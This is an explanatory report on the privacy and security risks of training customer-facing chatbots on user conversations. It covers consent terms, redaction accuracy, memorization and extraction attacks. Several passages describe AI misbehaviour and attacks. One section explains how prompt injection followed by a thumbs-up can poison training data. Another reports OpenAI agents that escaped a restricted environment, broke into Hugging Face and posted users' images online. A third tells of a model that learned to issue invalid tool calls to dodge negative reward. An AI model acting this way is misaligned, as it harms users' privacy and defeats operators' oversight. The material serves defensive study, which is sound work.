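# Security of training data and model updates in customer-facing generative AI systems

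## How customer conversations become training data

Customer-facing generative AI systems are chatbots and assistants that compose replies to a company's customers. Most run on a large language model, a program that writes text one fragment at a time and is trained on a very large body of existing text. Many companies continue training the model after launch on what customers typed, what the assistant answered, and how customers rated the answer or reacted to it. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), for example, the company trains on the inputs and outputs of individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. Because people outside the company write part of this training data, the model can absorb private details, hostile users can steer it, and sincere feedback can make it worse.

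An update here means a new version of a deployed model that a company makes by training it further. Rewriting the assistant's instructions or adding a page to the document store it searches also changes its answers, but neither changes the model.

### Why companies want the data

One reason companies train their own models is to save money. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, runs an assistant that handles complaints about late, missing or spoiled food in seven markets, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) describes how the company trained its own smaller model to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Full replacement lowers the cost per service order by 70.5%, not counting research, storage and extra operations staff, and cuts the median response time by 27.7%. The company also gains control over how the model behaves, when it is updated and where the data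 goes.

Old conversation logs were only enough to get Meituan's model started. The first version, trained to imitate those conversations, completed 93.0% of simulated cases, but reviewers confirmed failures in 6.42% of them, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The remaining errors occurred in rare situations and appeared only once the new model was acting on its own. Five further updates, each built on the model's own failures, reduced the failure rate to 1.97%, and customer satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4 to a statistical tie. The company also had to keep training the model because the business rules kept changing during this time.

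Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, report a similar gain in efficiency inside NVIDIA, where a model one-tenth the size took over routing employees' questions, with 96% accuracy and 70% less delay. Real users are also hard to replace. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who work on the coding assistant Cursor, point out that a company can simulate the computer an assistant works on far more easily than the person giving it instructions.

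### What training changes

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it combines with the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, or fragment of text. Fine-tuning changes these weights by training the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

In the simplest case, the training program takes a logged reply and checks, token by token, what probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 2.3 if the model gave the token a 10% chance and about 0.7 if it gave 50%. The program then uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and adjusts the weight slightly that way. Meituan's first training run took 467 such steps, each using 32 conversations, for a total of roughly 15,000 conversations.

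Each training example slightly changes very many weights, so deleting the log afterwards does not undo the training. Although these changes are small and spread out, a model can memorize particular examples, storing them closely enough for someone to recover them. To save computing power, companies often train an adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of the whole model. The most common kind is LoRA. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

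### One conversation, from log to release

In this report's running example, an invented retailer's support assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, and customers rate 20,000 of them. Every month the retailer trains an update on 50,000 conversations, made up of all the rated ones and 30,000 drawn from the other 980,000. Rated conversations are therefore 2% of the traffic but 40% of the training data. A customer can guarantee that a conversation is selected by tapping thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which raises its chance from about 3% to 100%.

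Real feedback can be this scarce or scarcer. NVIDIA's assistant received 495 thumbs-down in three months at about 2,000 queries a week, or just under 2% of queries. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages.

Suppose one of the retailer's customers writes that her parcel never came, and gives her name and address. The assistant answers that the parcel is still on its way, but it has not looked up the order, which the retailer's system lists as delivered. The customer presses thumbs-down.

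The log contains more than what the customer typed. For each answer, NVIDIA's assistant stores the question, the reply, the reworded search query, the retrieved material, the prompts, the reasoning trace and the results of safety checks. A second database holds users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the reasons they give for them, and a pipeline joins the two. The retailer's log could include order history that the customer never mentioned.

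Her rating has already secured her conversation a place in the training data. Choosing conversations purely at random for the 30,000 unrated places would reproduce the imbalance in the traffic. At Meituan, a single type of complaint once accounted for 37.8% of conversations. Meituan therefore divides its initial training set as evenly as it can across regions and types of complaint, using every available conversation for scarce types. Cleaning then removes duplicates and broken records. It also includes redaction, which means finding personal details in text and removing or replacing them. If redaction works, her name and address are removed or replaced at this stage.

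Labelling is harder, because a thumbs-down does not show what went wrong. The customer may be angry at the courier, for example. Meituan has an outside model examine the evidence and a separate reviewer challenge the finding, then decides whether the fault lay with the model, the written policy or a broken tool. Only the model's errors lead to training. For those, the company cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision and writes a repair using only information available to the assistant at that point. In the parcel case, the repair could look up the order but could not say that the parcel had been delivered, because the assistant had not yet checked.

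Other companies get their labels more directly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Agent-in-the-Loop* how 40 Airbnb support staff compared two suggested replies while serving customers and recorded whether they used one, in more than 5,000 cases. A judge model (a language model that grades text) then removed 34.5% of the examples, and the rest were used to train the model that writes replies. For a coding assistant, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats the user's next message as an implicit rating. A judge model labels whether the user was displeased and, separately, whether the displeasure was fair, because people sometimes reject work that followed their instructions exactly.

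Each newly trained model is a candidate that must pass tests before release. Meituan runs each candidate through a fixed set of simulated cases, 559 in the published comparison, and requires it to match or exceed the current version's combined score. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month for one Copilot feature and tests them first on set cases, then with its own and Microsoft's engineers, and finally on a small share of live requests. Meituan also compares the candidate with the established model on live traffic. A person must approve the release, and the previous version stays available as a fallback.

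After release, the new model's answers fill the next month's log, so an error that survives one round affects the training data for the next. Airbnb has cut this cycle from three months to weeks, and Cursor can release a new checkpoint every five hours.

### Four uses of the same conversations

The most direct use is imitation, in which fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce the replies found in good transcripts. The customer controls the prompt, which serves as context for the reply. In Meituan's first run, the loss counted only the assistant's tokens, so the customer's words were not a training target. A customer's words can still become a target if the assistant repeats them in its reply, for example to confirm an address. Users sometimes write part of the answer too. For example, GitHub lists outputs "accepted or modified by you" among the data it may use.

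Preference tuning makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The customer controls the prompt and the rating, which determines whether the model's reply is treated as preferred or rejected. A malicious rater can therefore do harm just by approving the model's bad answers. Methods that learn from pairs also need a second reply for comparison, which a thumbs-down alone does not provide. This is why Airbnb's staff see two candidate replies and Meituan writes a corrected reply to pair with the original.

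The training method matters as much as the data. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on the same repairs in three ways, using 280 repairs for the version they deployed. Imitation made the model emit tool calls (requests to other software) without stopping. After preference tuning, the model passed the customer to a human in the first turn and completed 15.1% of simulated cases, down from 95.2% before the update. The third method, self-distillation, gave a frozen copy of the model the diagnosis and the repair, then moved the working model's token probabilities toward those of the copy. That version completed 94.1%. The team blames the small dataset, since imitation had worked well on one about fifty times larger.

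Reinforcement learning turns a user's reaction into a numerical reward and makes high-reward behavior more likely. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified reward for a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Showing nothing gives 0, so the best policy is to show a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. With a more elaborate version of this reward, Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

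Where reactions are rare, a company can train a second model to predict them. Meta trained one to estimate the chance that a reply will earn a heart. Using that estimate as a reward in training the chatbot raised hearts by as much as 28% in a live test, but somewhat reduced measured helpfulness and safety. Meituan decided against using rewards because most of its customers leave no rating, and the ratings it does get come at the end of a conversation and depend on couriers and food as well as on the assistant. When a company trains on reactions, customers control both the prompt and their reactions, including some that few people would think of as feedback, such as keeping an edit or sending an annoyed follow-up.

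The last use is to train filters, which leaves the assistant's own weights unchanged. Filters are separate models that score messages or replies for signs of misuse such as fraud, and companies can train them on conversations that reviewers have already judged. Meituan runs a similar cycle of review and retraining for a screener that looks for service failures rather than abuse. Confirmed failures become positive examples, acceptable cases become negative ones, and undecided cases become neither. Reviewers also check some low-scoring conversations, so that the training data is not limited to the kinds of failure the screener already catches. When a misuse filter is trained on customers' messages, customers control the text, and an abuser would aim to get harmful messages included among the harmless examples.

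### Privacy, integrity and quality

A company that trains this way needs to protect the privacy of the people in the data, the integrity of the model's behavior (nobody should be able to plant behavior the company did not choose), and the model's quality over time. Not all of the risks come from attackers.

| Source of harm | Privacy | Integrity | Quality over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Question the assistant until it outputs memorized text, or steal the logs | Open accounts to plant conversations, or break in and alter files | Flood the service with junk ratings |
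| Customers | Type in other people's details | Write or rate conversations to favor a chosen answer | Rate in bad faith out of anger at a policy |
| Staff | Read or copy logs without need | Change labels, datasets or checkpoints | Label carelessly, or approve a weak update |
| Suppliers | Leak transcripts sent out for labelling | Deliver a base model with a backdoor, a behavior that appears only with a particular trigger | Change a judge model without notice |
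| Nobody on purpose | Redaction misses an address | A logging fault swaps accepted and rejected replies | Training on new failures erases older skills |

Security standards cover the first two columns better than the third. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, includes privacy and integrity among its main categories but leaves out failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. Those failures can enter a model through the same pipeline. Cursor's engineers, for example, at first discarded any example in which the assistant issued an invalid tool call. The assistant therefore avoided a negative reward when it made an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail. Although no user had attacked the system, training made such calls more common until the engineers began counting them as failures.

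### Poisoning and prompt injection

Poisoning means placing examples or ratings in training data to change what the model does. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker alters only the data, from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training procedure. A customer can normally alter only the data, but a member of staff or a supplier may be able to do either.

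In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions into something the assistant reads, such as a chat message or a web page, and the assistant follows them against the operator's wishes. Poisoning also begins with hostile text, but it changes the model itself. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places poisoning mainly in pre-training and fine-tuning, and prompt injection after deployment. If a message tricks the retailer's assistant into granting a refund, the model's weights don't change, and the next customer is unaffected unless the text was saved in a stored memory or a shared document. But if the model learns to grant such refunds from planted conversations, the behavior arrives with the next update, can reach every customer, and remains after the session is cleared.

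A prompt injection attack can also poison the training data. If a customer uses injection to get a refund and then presses thumbs-up, the retailer's selection rule adds that conversation to the data for the next update, labeled as good service.

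## Choosing, cleaning and storing the conversations

The retailer has to know which of the month's million conversations it may train on before it picks 50,000 for an update. For most consumer chatbots, the terms of service determine this, and the company may usually use a conversation unless the customer has objected.

### Permission to train

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined 28 policies, help pages and notices from six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most were the versions in force in May 2025. They concluded that all six developers train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence on Amazon is thinner because its written policies do not mention AI training, so the researchers had to rely on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. They found no clear way to opt out in Amazon's or Meta's policies.

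These practices are hard for customers to find. OpenAI spread its rules over at least six documents, and nearly every company described some practices only on a linked page, not in its main policy. Only Microsoft described removing particular details, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, from chats. The study covers only what companies disclose, so others may also remove such details before training without saying so.

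Providers typically do not train on data from organizations that pay for a business service by default. King and colleagues call this division between consumer and business customers a two-tiered system, and the terms in force in late 2026 keep it. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user turns off a setting named "Improve the model for everyone", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*. OpenAI excludes data from business, enterprise and API accounts (those that connect a company's own software to the model) unless an administrator opts in.

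Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on August 28, 2025, introduced a setting that controls this training for Free, Pro and Max plans, but not for commercial services. The change took effect on October 8, 2025, according to the company's running log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, and the latest revision, effective July 8, 2026, keeps the setting. Anthropic describes the setting as a choice to allow training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls the change a move to opt-out because the company may use the data unless the user disables the setting, which matters most for people who never open their settings.

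Opting out does not exclude every chat from training. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (March 16, 2026), the company may still use chats that its systems flag for safety review, including to train models used by its safeguards team. If a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years. *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, an undated Anthropic help page, lists such feedback among the material the company may use to improve its models. Anthropic does not train on incognito chats, even when the training setting is on. It also excludes raw files from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies the text into the chat.

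The feedback exception would matter a lot to the retailer, which trains on every rated conversation. If one customer in ten has opted out, and these customers rate as often as everyone else, then 2,000 of the 20,000 rated conversations come from people who declined to have their chats used. The customer with the missing parcel probably sees her thumbs-down as a complaint about one answer, and may not realize that it also lets the retailer use the rest of the chat, including her address. The retailer could let the opt-out override the rating and lose those 2,000 examples, or ask for permission next to the thumbs buttons.

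A retailer that builds its assistant on another company's model also can't rely on that company's promise not to train on the conversations. Anthropic describes itself as a processor, which handles data on behalf of its commercial customers, and each customer as the controller, which decides what happens to the data. If the retailer trains its own model on copies of the conversations, the retailer's privacy policy applies, not the model provider's.

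Permission can also change during the month. The retailer needs to store the date, the version of the terms and the customer's choice with each conversation, and check whether that choice has changed when it assembles the training set. A customer who opts out later can keep her chats out of future updates, but removing them from a model already trained on them is much harder.

### Using old data for a new purpose

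Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a company must specify why it collects personal data. It may not use the data for an incompatible purpose unless it has consent or a specific law allows it. To judge compatibility, the company considers how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards it has. For example, a customer may give a retailer's AI assistant her address so that the retailer can trace a parcel. Training the assistant to trace parcels better is fairly close to that purpose, but training a model to guess which customers would pay higher prices is much further from it.

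The company also needs a legal basis for the training, such as consent or legitimate interests. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how a company relying on legitimate interests must weigh its interest, and the necessity of the processing, against the rights of the people affected, especially children. The commission is Ireland's privacy regulator and leads EU supervision of many of the largest technology companies, which have their European headquarters there. The retailer will struggle to show that keeping names was necessary if conversations without them train the assistant just as well.

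According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on December 4, several companies had planned to train on private messages that their AI agents could reach once a user connected an account, but have now committed not to. The regulator considers this kind of training a breach of the GDPR and a serious intrusion on both users and non-users, since people who write to an agent's owner probably don't know that the agent exists.

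Support logs contain a milder form of the same problem. When a customer sends a present, she enters the recipient's name and address, and nobody has asked the recipient. The Data Protection Commission also told companies that they may train on health data and other specially protected data only if they fully comply with the GDPR. The retailer will collect health data whenever a customer explains why she needs a medical product by a certain date.

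The United States has no general federal privacy law, so its regulators rely more on holding companies to their promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, warned in February 2024 that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and discloses this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The FTC had applied the same principle in 2004, when it settled a case against Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had rented out customers' details after promising not to, then rewritten its policy and applied the new version to details it already held. The settlement barred it from making such changes retroactively without customers' explicit consent. The safest option for a retailer that adds a training clause to its terms is to train only on conversations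 that take place afterwards.

Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, treated the permission users had given for its earlier apps as covering a new product. Those apps, including Science of Love, analyzed people's KakaoTalk messages to tell them how a partner felt about them. Scatter Lab then used the messages to build Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman, and launched it in December 2020. The company withdrew Iruda within weeks, after users complained about replies that were hateful or contained what looked like real people's names and addresses.

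In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. The regulator found that the company had used roughly 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. The apps' privacy policies listed "new service development" as a purpose, and users had agreed to them by logging in. The regulator decided that this was not consent, because people seeking advice about a relationship could not have expected their messages to end up in a chatbot.

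Iruda chose its replies from a database of about 100 million messages that women in their twenties had written, so it could send a user a stranger's exact words even if the model had memorized nothing. Much of the material also came from the other person in each conversation, who may never have used the app.

### Finding and removing personal details

Once the retailer knows which conversations it may use, it has to find the personal details in them. The simpler method is pattern matching, in which a programmer writes a rule that describes the shape of a detail, such as some characters, an @ sign and a domain name for an email address. With payment cards, the program can also check the last digit, which is calculated from the others. Such rules are fast, cheap to run and predictable, but they do badly on details without a fixed shape. For example, they can't distinguish the name Rose from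 the flower, or a customer's home address from a shop's.

Context-aware detection uses a trained model to judge each word by the words around it. OpenAI released one such model, Privacy Filter, as a free download in April 2026. Attackers have since published a malicious copy, so it matters where a company downloads it from. Privacy Filter looks for eight kinds of detail: people's names, physical addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates such as birthdays, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It has no category for health or religion.

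OpenAI (2026) describes the design in the model card, the technical document released with the model. The company first trained the model to predict the next token, like a chatbot, then replaced the part that produces text with one that labels it. It also let the model read in both directions, so each layer takes in up to 128 tokens on either side of the one it is labeling. The model has 1.5 billion weights but uses only 50 million at a time, and it can run on a laptop.

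For each token, the model computes 33 scores, one for ordinary text and one for each combination of the eight kinds of personal detail and four positions. A token's position is whether it begins a detail, continues it, ends it, or is the whole of it. A final step then chooses the highest-scoring valid sequence of labels, so that an address, for example, can't end before it has begun. A company can adjust this step so that the filter flags more text, which catches more personal details but also removes more harmless words.

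Two measures describe that trade-off. Recall is the share of personal details that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged text that is personal. On a large benchmark of artificial text, OpenAI measured recall of 98.0% and precision of 94.0%. Many of the apparent false alarms were personal details that were not labelled in the benchmark. After OpenAI excluded those, precision rose to 96.8% and recall was 98.1%. Neither set of figures includes details that both the labels and the filter missed, so true recall could be lower.

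Suppose the retailer's 50,000 conversations contain 60,000 personal details and its filter has a recall of 97%. The filter catches 58,200 details and leaves 1,800 in the training data. If each of those is in a different conversation, 3.6% of the conversations still contain a name, number or address. If the filter's precision is 96.8%, it also removes about 1,900 harmless pieces of text.

Real performance could be much worse than 97%. OpenAI also tested the filter on artificial medical and legal questions, which differ somewhat from the filter's training data. Recall fell to 79.5%, and at that rate the retailer's filter would miss 12,300 details. Precision fell to 41.4%, partly because that dataset counts only the details of the person asking the question and treats everyone else's as harmless. Fine-tuning the filter on a tenth of the dataset's training examples raised both figures to about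 96%. A company with unusual text has good reason to label some of its own conversations and fine-tune the filter on them.

The filter also depends heavily on hints. OpenAI wrote simple artificial sentences in which a hint, such as a mention of a home phone number, came before the detail, came after it, or was missing. The share of details that the filter caught varied widely:

| Kind of detail | Hint before | Hint after | No hint |
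|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Person's name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Physical address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight kinds | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

The figures for addresses would worry a retailer, since customers often give their address when they report a delivery problem. The filter was tested on artificial sentences and may do better on real chats, but the retailer should measure its recall for addresses separately. For phone numbers, a simpler precaution is to run the filter on the whole conversation instead of on each message separately. In a support chat, the assistant asks for a number and the customer often replies with only the digits, so the hint that they are a phone number is in the assistant's message.

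Customers also write personal details in ways that make them harder for the filter to detect. Recall was 67.4% when OpenAI spelled out digits as words, as a phone transcript might, and 63.1% when it added odd spacing. The company warns that the filter may miss uncommon names and names that follow regional customs. In its tests on other languages, recall ranged from 93.1% in Portuguese to 80.1% in Hausa. Customers whose names or languages were rare in the filter's training data would probably account for a disproportionate share of the retailer's 1,800 missed details.

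To estimate its own filter's recall, the retailer can have people mark every personal detail in a random sample of conversations. If 500 conversations contain 600 details and the filter misses 18, its estimated recall is 97%. If the details are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the full training set could contain roughly 1,000 to 2,600 missed details. A larger sample would narrow that range but expose more unredacted conversations to staff.

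Deleting personal details can leave sentences that make no sense. Replacing them with a label such as "name" keeps the meaning, but a model trained on these transcripts may greet customers with the label. Made-up details read naturally if the same person keeps the same false name throughout the conversation, although the retailer has to make sure that an invented phone number doesn't belong to anybody.

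### Identifying someone without a name

Even perfect redaction would leave some people identifiable. The Data Protection Commission defines personal data as information about a living person who is identified or identifiable. Facts about a person's body, finances or social position can identify them indirectly.

A few ordinary facts can together identify someone. Suppose a customer mentions that she lives in a town of 8,000 people, teaches at its school and has just had twins. If the school has 40 teachers and one teacher in 100 has newborn twins, the expected number of matches is 0.4. She is very likely the only one, and anyone in the town could work out who she is. None of the three facts fits any of Privacy Filter's categories.

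In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with each user's name replaced by a number. Within days, New York Times reporters had identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. A chat can reveal more than a list of searches. King and colleagues point out that people talking to a chatbot explain the circumstances behind a fact, and that language models can infer personal information from such context.

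The retailer could drop any conversation that contains an unusual combination of facts, or have a person or a model rewrite it in more general terms. Doing this to many conversations would weaken the training data, because unusual conversations are often the useful ones, as Meituan's trouble with rare situations suggests.

Companies commonly separate the text from the customer's account as well. Anthropic removes the link to a user's ID before it uses a chat. This stops staff from looking up what a particular customer wrote, but it doesn't remove identifying facts from the text itself. If the retailer destroys the link, it also can't find a customer's conversations when she asks for their deletion. It could instead replace her account number with a code and keep the key linking the two in a separate system that few people can open. As long as the retailer holds that key, the GDPR still treats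 the conversations as personal data.

### How long to keep conversations, and who can read them

Retention periods often depend on whether the company trains on the data. Anthropic keeps consumers' chats for five years if they allow training and for 30 days if they don't. According to King and colleagues, in May 2025 Google kept chats with its Gemini chatbot for 18 months by default, but kept them for three years, detached from the user's account, if human reviewers had read them. Meta gave no fixed period. All six companies in the study appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

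If the retailer kept every conversation for five years, it would hold 60 million, of which it would have used only 3 million for training. If it kept those 3 million for five years and deleted the rest after 30 days, it would hold just under 4 million, and a thief who copied everything would get about one-fifteenth as many.

The timing of redaction makes a similar difference. If all conversations contain personal details at the same rate as the training set, a month's log holds 1.2 million such details. Redacting only the 50,000 selected conversations removes 60,000 of them and leaves the other 1.14 million in the log. The support team needs the original conversations while a case is open, because it cannot trace a parcel without an address. Once the case is closed, the retailer could replace the original with a redacted copy.

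Businesses that buy access to a model have often been able to insist that the supplier keep none of their data. Under *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, however, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days since June 9, 2026, including those of organizations that had arranged for no retention. The policy is for trust and safety purposes and applies on every platform that offers the models. On November 23, Anthropic relaxed the rule and let enterprise customers keep the prompts and responses on their own servers, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. A retailer that uses such a model should therefore check the retention terms for that model, not only its general contract terms.

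People also read stored conversations. Google and OpenAI tell users that people may review chats for training, and King and colleagues found that both companies warn users not to enter anything they would not want others to see. Contract workers at Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifiable information in the chats they reviewed, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chat data they received. Reviewers at the retailer could do most labeling from redacted copies. The few who need the originals could open them one case at a time, with each access logged and bulk downloads blocked.

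A supplier that runs assistants for several retailers also has to keep their data apart. Separate databases and encryption keys stop one retailer's staff from reading another's logs. But if the supplier trains a single shared model on all the logs, one retailer's assistant could still repeat another's customer details or unpublished refund rules. Training a separate adapter for each retailer prevents this, though each adapter learns from less data, and a small retailer may not have enough.

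### The 53 ChatGPT images

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted ChatGPT users' uploaded images to image-hosting sites. The company had been reviewing its agents' behavior since July, when some of them escaped a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes the leak as the first publicly known case of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data.

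OpenAI counted 53 instances, but The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether this means 53 images or 53 users, some of whom may have uploaded several. The links were unlisted, so a stranger would have needed the exact address to open one. By the time of the announcement, the hosting sites had removed most of the images, and OpenAI was working with them to remove the rest. OpenAI declined to say when the agents had posted the images or whether they showed real people, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*.

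The images came from users who had not opted out of training. The agents sent them out from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems. Because the agents could open the image files directly, no model had to memorize them, and methods that reduce memorization would not have prevented the leaks. Restricting which files an agent can open, and which outside sites it can send data to, addresses the problem more directly. The leaks happened before OpenAI added safeguards in response to the Hugging Face break-in.

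OpenAI had cleaned the data first. Constantin reports that the company removes account details, then runs a version of Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. The public version works only on text, so it could not blur a face or the address on a photographed parcel. Microsoft's policy describes removing metadata from images and blurring faces. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that its anonymized data might still contain personal information.

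OpenAI also said that it cannot trace the images back to user accounts. This protects users from anyone inside the company who might look them up, but it also means OpenAI cannot use account records to work out whom to warn.

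## Measuring what a trained model reveals about its data

Even with a redaction filter that catches 97% of personal details, the retailer's update trains the model on about 1,800 names, numbers and addresses. Many of them may leave no recoverable trace. To find out how many leave a trace, the retailer has to decide what counts as one, attack its own model, and work out what it can conclude from a failed attack.

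### What counts as memorization

Under the usual definition, a model has memorized a training example if it produces the rest of the example (the suffix) when given the beginning (the prefix). Suppose the training data includes a line the assistant once wrote, "Your replacement will go to Dana Whitlock, 14 Larch Row." The updated model has memorized that line if it completes "Your replacement will go to Dana Whitlock" with the address.

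This version needs a rule for deciding when the output matches the training data. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, lists several, from a shared keyword to classification by a second model as a paraphrase. Under looser rules, more output counts as memorized, so published rates measured under different rules may not be comparable.

A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the suffix from that example. Work email addresses, for instance, are often based on the person's name, so a model can guess some of them. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model for 100 people's email addresses, none of which it had trained on, and it got 13 right.

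Counterfactual memorization deals with this by comparing models trained with and without the example:

mem(*x*) = (average performance on *x* of models trained with *x*) − (average performance on *x* of models trained without *x*)

If models trained with Dana Whitlock's line give her address 30% of the time and models trained without it give it 1% of the time, the score is 0.29. For a guessable email address, the two figures might be 95% and 90%, and the score only 0.05. Computing the score properly requires training many models. A substitute that takes less computation is to put randomly generated strings into the training data, because a model that never trained on such a string could produce it only by luck.

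The number of training examples that contain the text also matters. Researchers call a string *k*-eidetic memorized if an attacker can extract it and it appears in at most *k* training examples. The retailer's returns address may appear in thousands of transcripts, and nobody is harmed if the model repeats it, but repeating a phone number from a single conversation could harm the person it belongs to.

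### What extraction and membership inference prove

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorization, which concerns a model's weights, from extraction, which concerns its output. A successful extraction proves that the model memorized the text and that at least one prompt retrieves it, but some memorized text may never appear in the output.

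According to Cooper, researchers in the field require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to claim that a model's output came from its training data, because shorter matches can be coincidences. Phone numbers are much shorter but also much harder to guess than ordinary prose. If seven digits are unknown and random, a guess has a one-in-ten-million chance of being right. A matching phone number is therefore still good evidence if it was not in the prompt and a model that never trained on it fails the same test.

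In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The simplest method uses the model's loss on the record, because training tends to lower the loss on the examples it includes. Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random outside record, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. According to *SOFT* (2025), most such attacks do little better than guessing on models that have only been pretrained, but do much better after even one pass of full fine-tuning over a dataset.

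Membership inference tests whether a record was in the training data but reveals no new text. Confirming that a record was there can still be harmful, for example if the dataset contains only complaints about a medical product. An attacker who extracts text from a model can also use membership inference to separate real training data from text the model invented.

Common privacy scores are poor at predicting which records a model will leak. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in training data and recovered them in 3,613 of 19,200 tests. They checked whether three such scores could distinguish the recovered values from the rest. A recent membership score had an AUC of 0.544, barely above chance, and the other two reached about 0.69. A retailer therefore can't use a membership score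 to find the few customers whose details will leak, and has to try extracting those details from the model instead.

### Extracting records from task bots

*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to customer service. A task bot is an assistant that completes set jobs, such as booking a table. After each customer message, the bot writes a structured summary of the request, called the dialogue state, and uses it to search a database. The dialogue state might contain the restaurant's name, the time, the number of guests and a phone number.

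The model learns to write these summaries, so the customer details in them become training targets. The same happens when an assistant repeats an address in its reply, or when the retailer's assistant puts an order number or address into a request to the order system.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on 8,438 conversations from MultiWOZ, a public dataset of bookings and travel inquiries. They trained an adapter, which they expected to make the attack harder. In the untargeted attack, they gave the model only the phrase that opens a summary and sampled 10,000 continuations. About 14% of the distinct summaries matched training data. The share rose to 42% when they kept only the 100 top-ranked results, using a score that corrects for stock phrases to which the model assigns high probability in any context.

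In the targeted attack, the attacker supplied part of a real summary and asked the model for the rest. In the best case, over 70% of the 100 top-ranked summaries were correct, and every individual value in them came from the training data.

These rates overstate the harm in one respect, because a summary counted as correct if it matched any part of a real one. For example, "train, Friday, two people" would count even though it could describe many customers. The correct summaries from plain sampling contained 1.6 details on average. The attacker also needs the model's token probabilities and a way to start the bot's hidden summary, and an ordinary chat window provides neither. Zhang and colleagues suggest that debugging logs or a poorly protected monitoring connection could expose parts of summaries.

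The results also show that one conversation can contain many copies of a detail. If a customer states a preference in the first of ten turns, it stays in the summary for the other nine unless she changes it. Details from early in a conversation were easier to extract, apparently because they were repeated more often. Removing duplicate conversations would not remove these copies.

### How many copies it takes

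Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, measured how repetition affects the extraction of phone numbers. They fine-tuned two small models on 14,500 ordinary emails from the energy company Enron, plus 2,000 emails that each contained a phone number. Half of those 2,000 appeared once, and the rest appeared two to five times. They then gave each model the text before the number and let it continue with its most likely tokens. An extraction counted as successful only if every digit matched.

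| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
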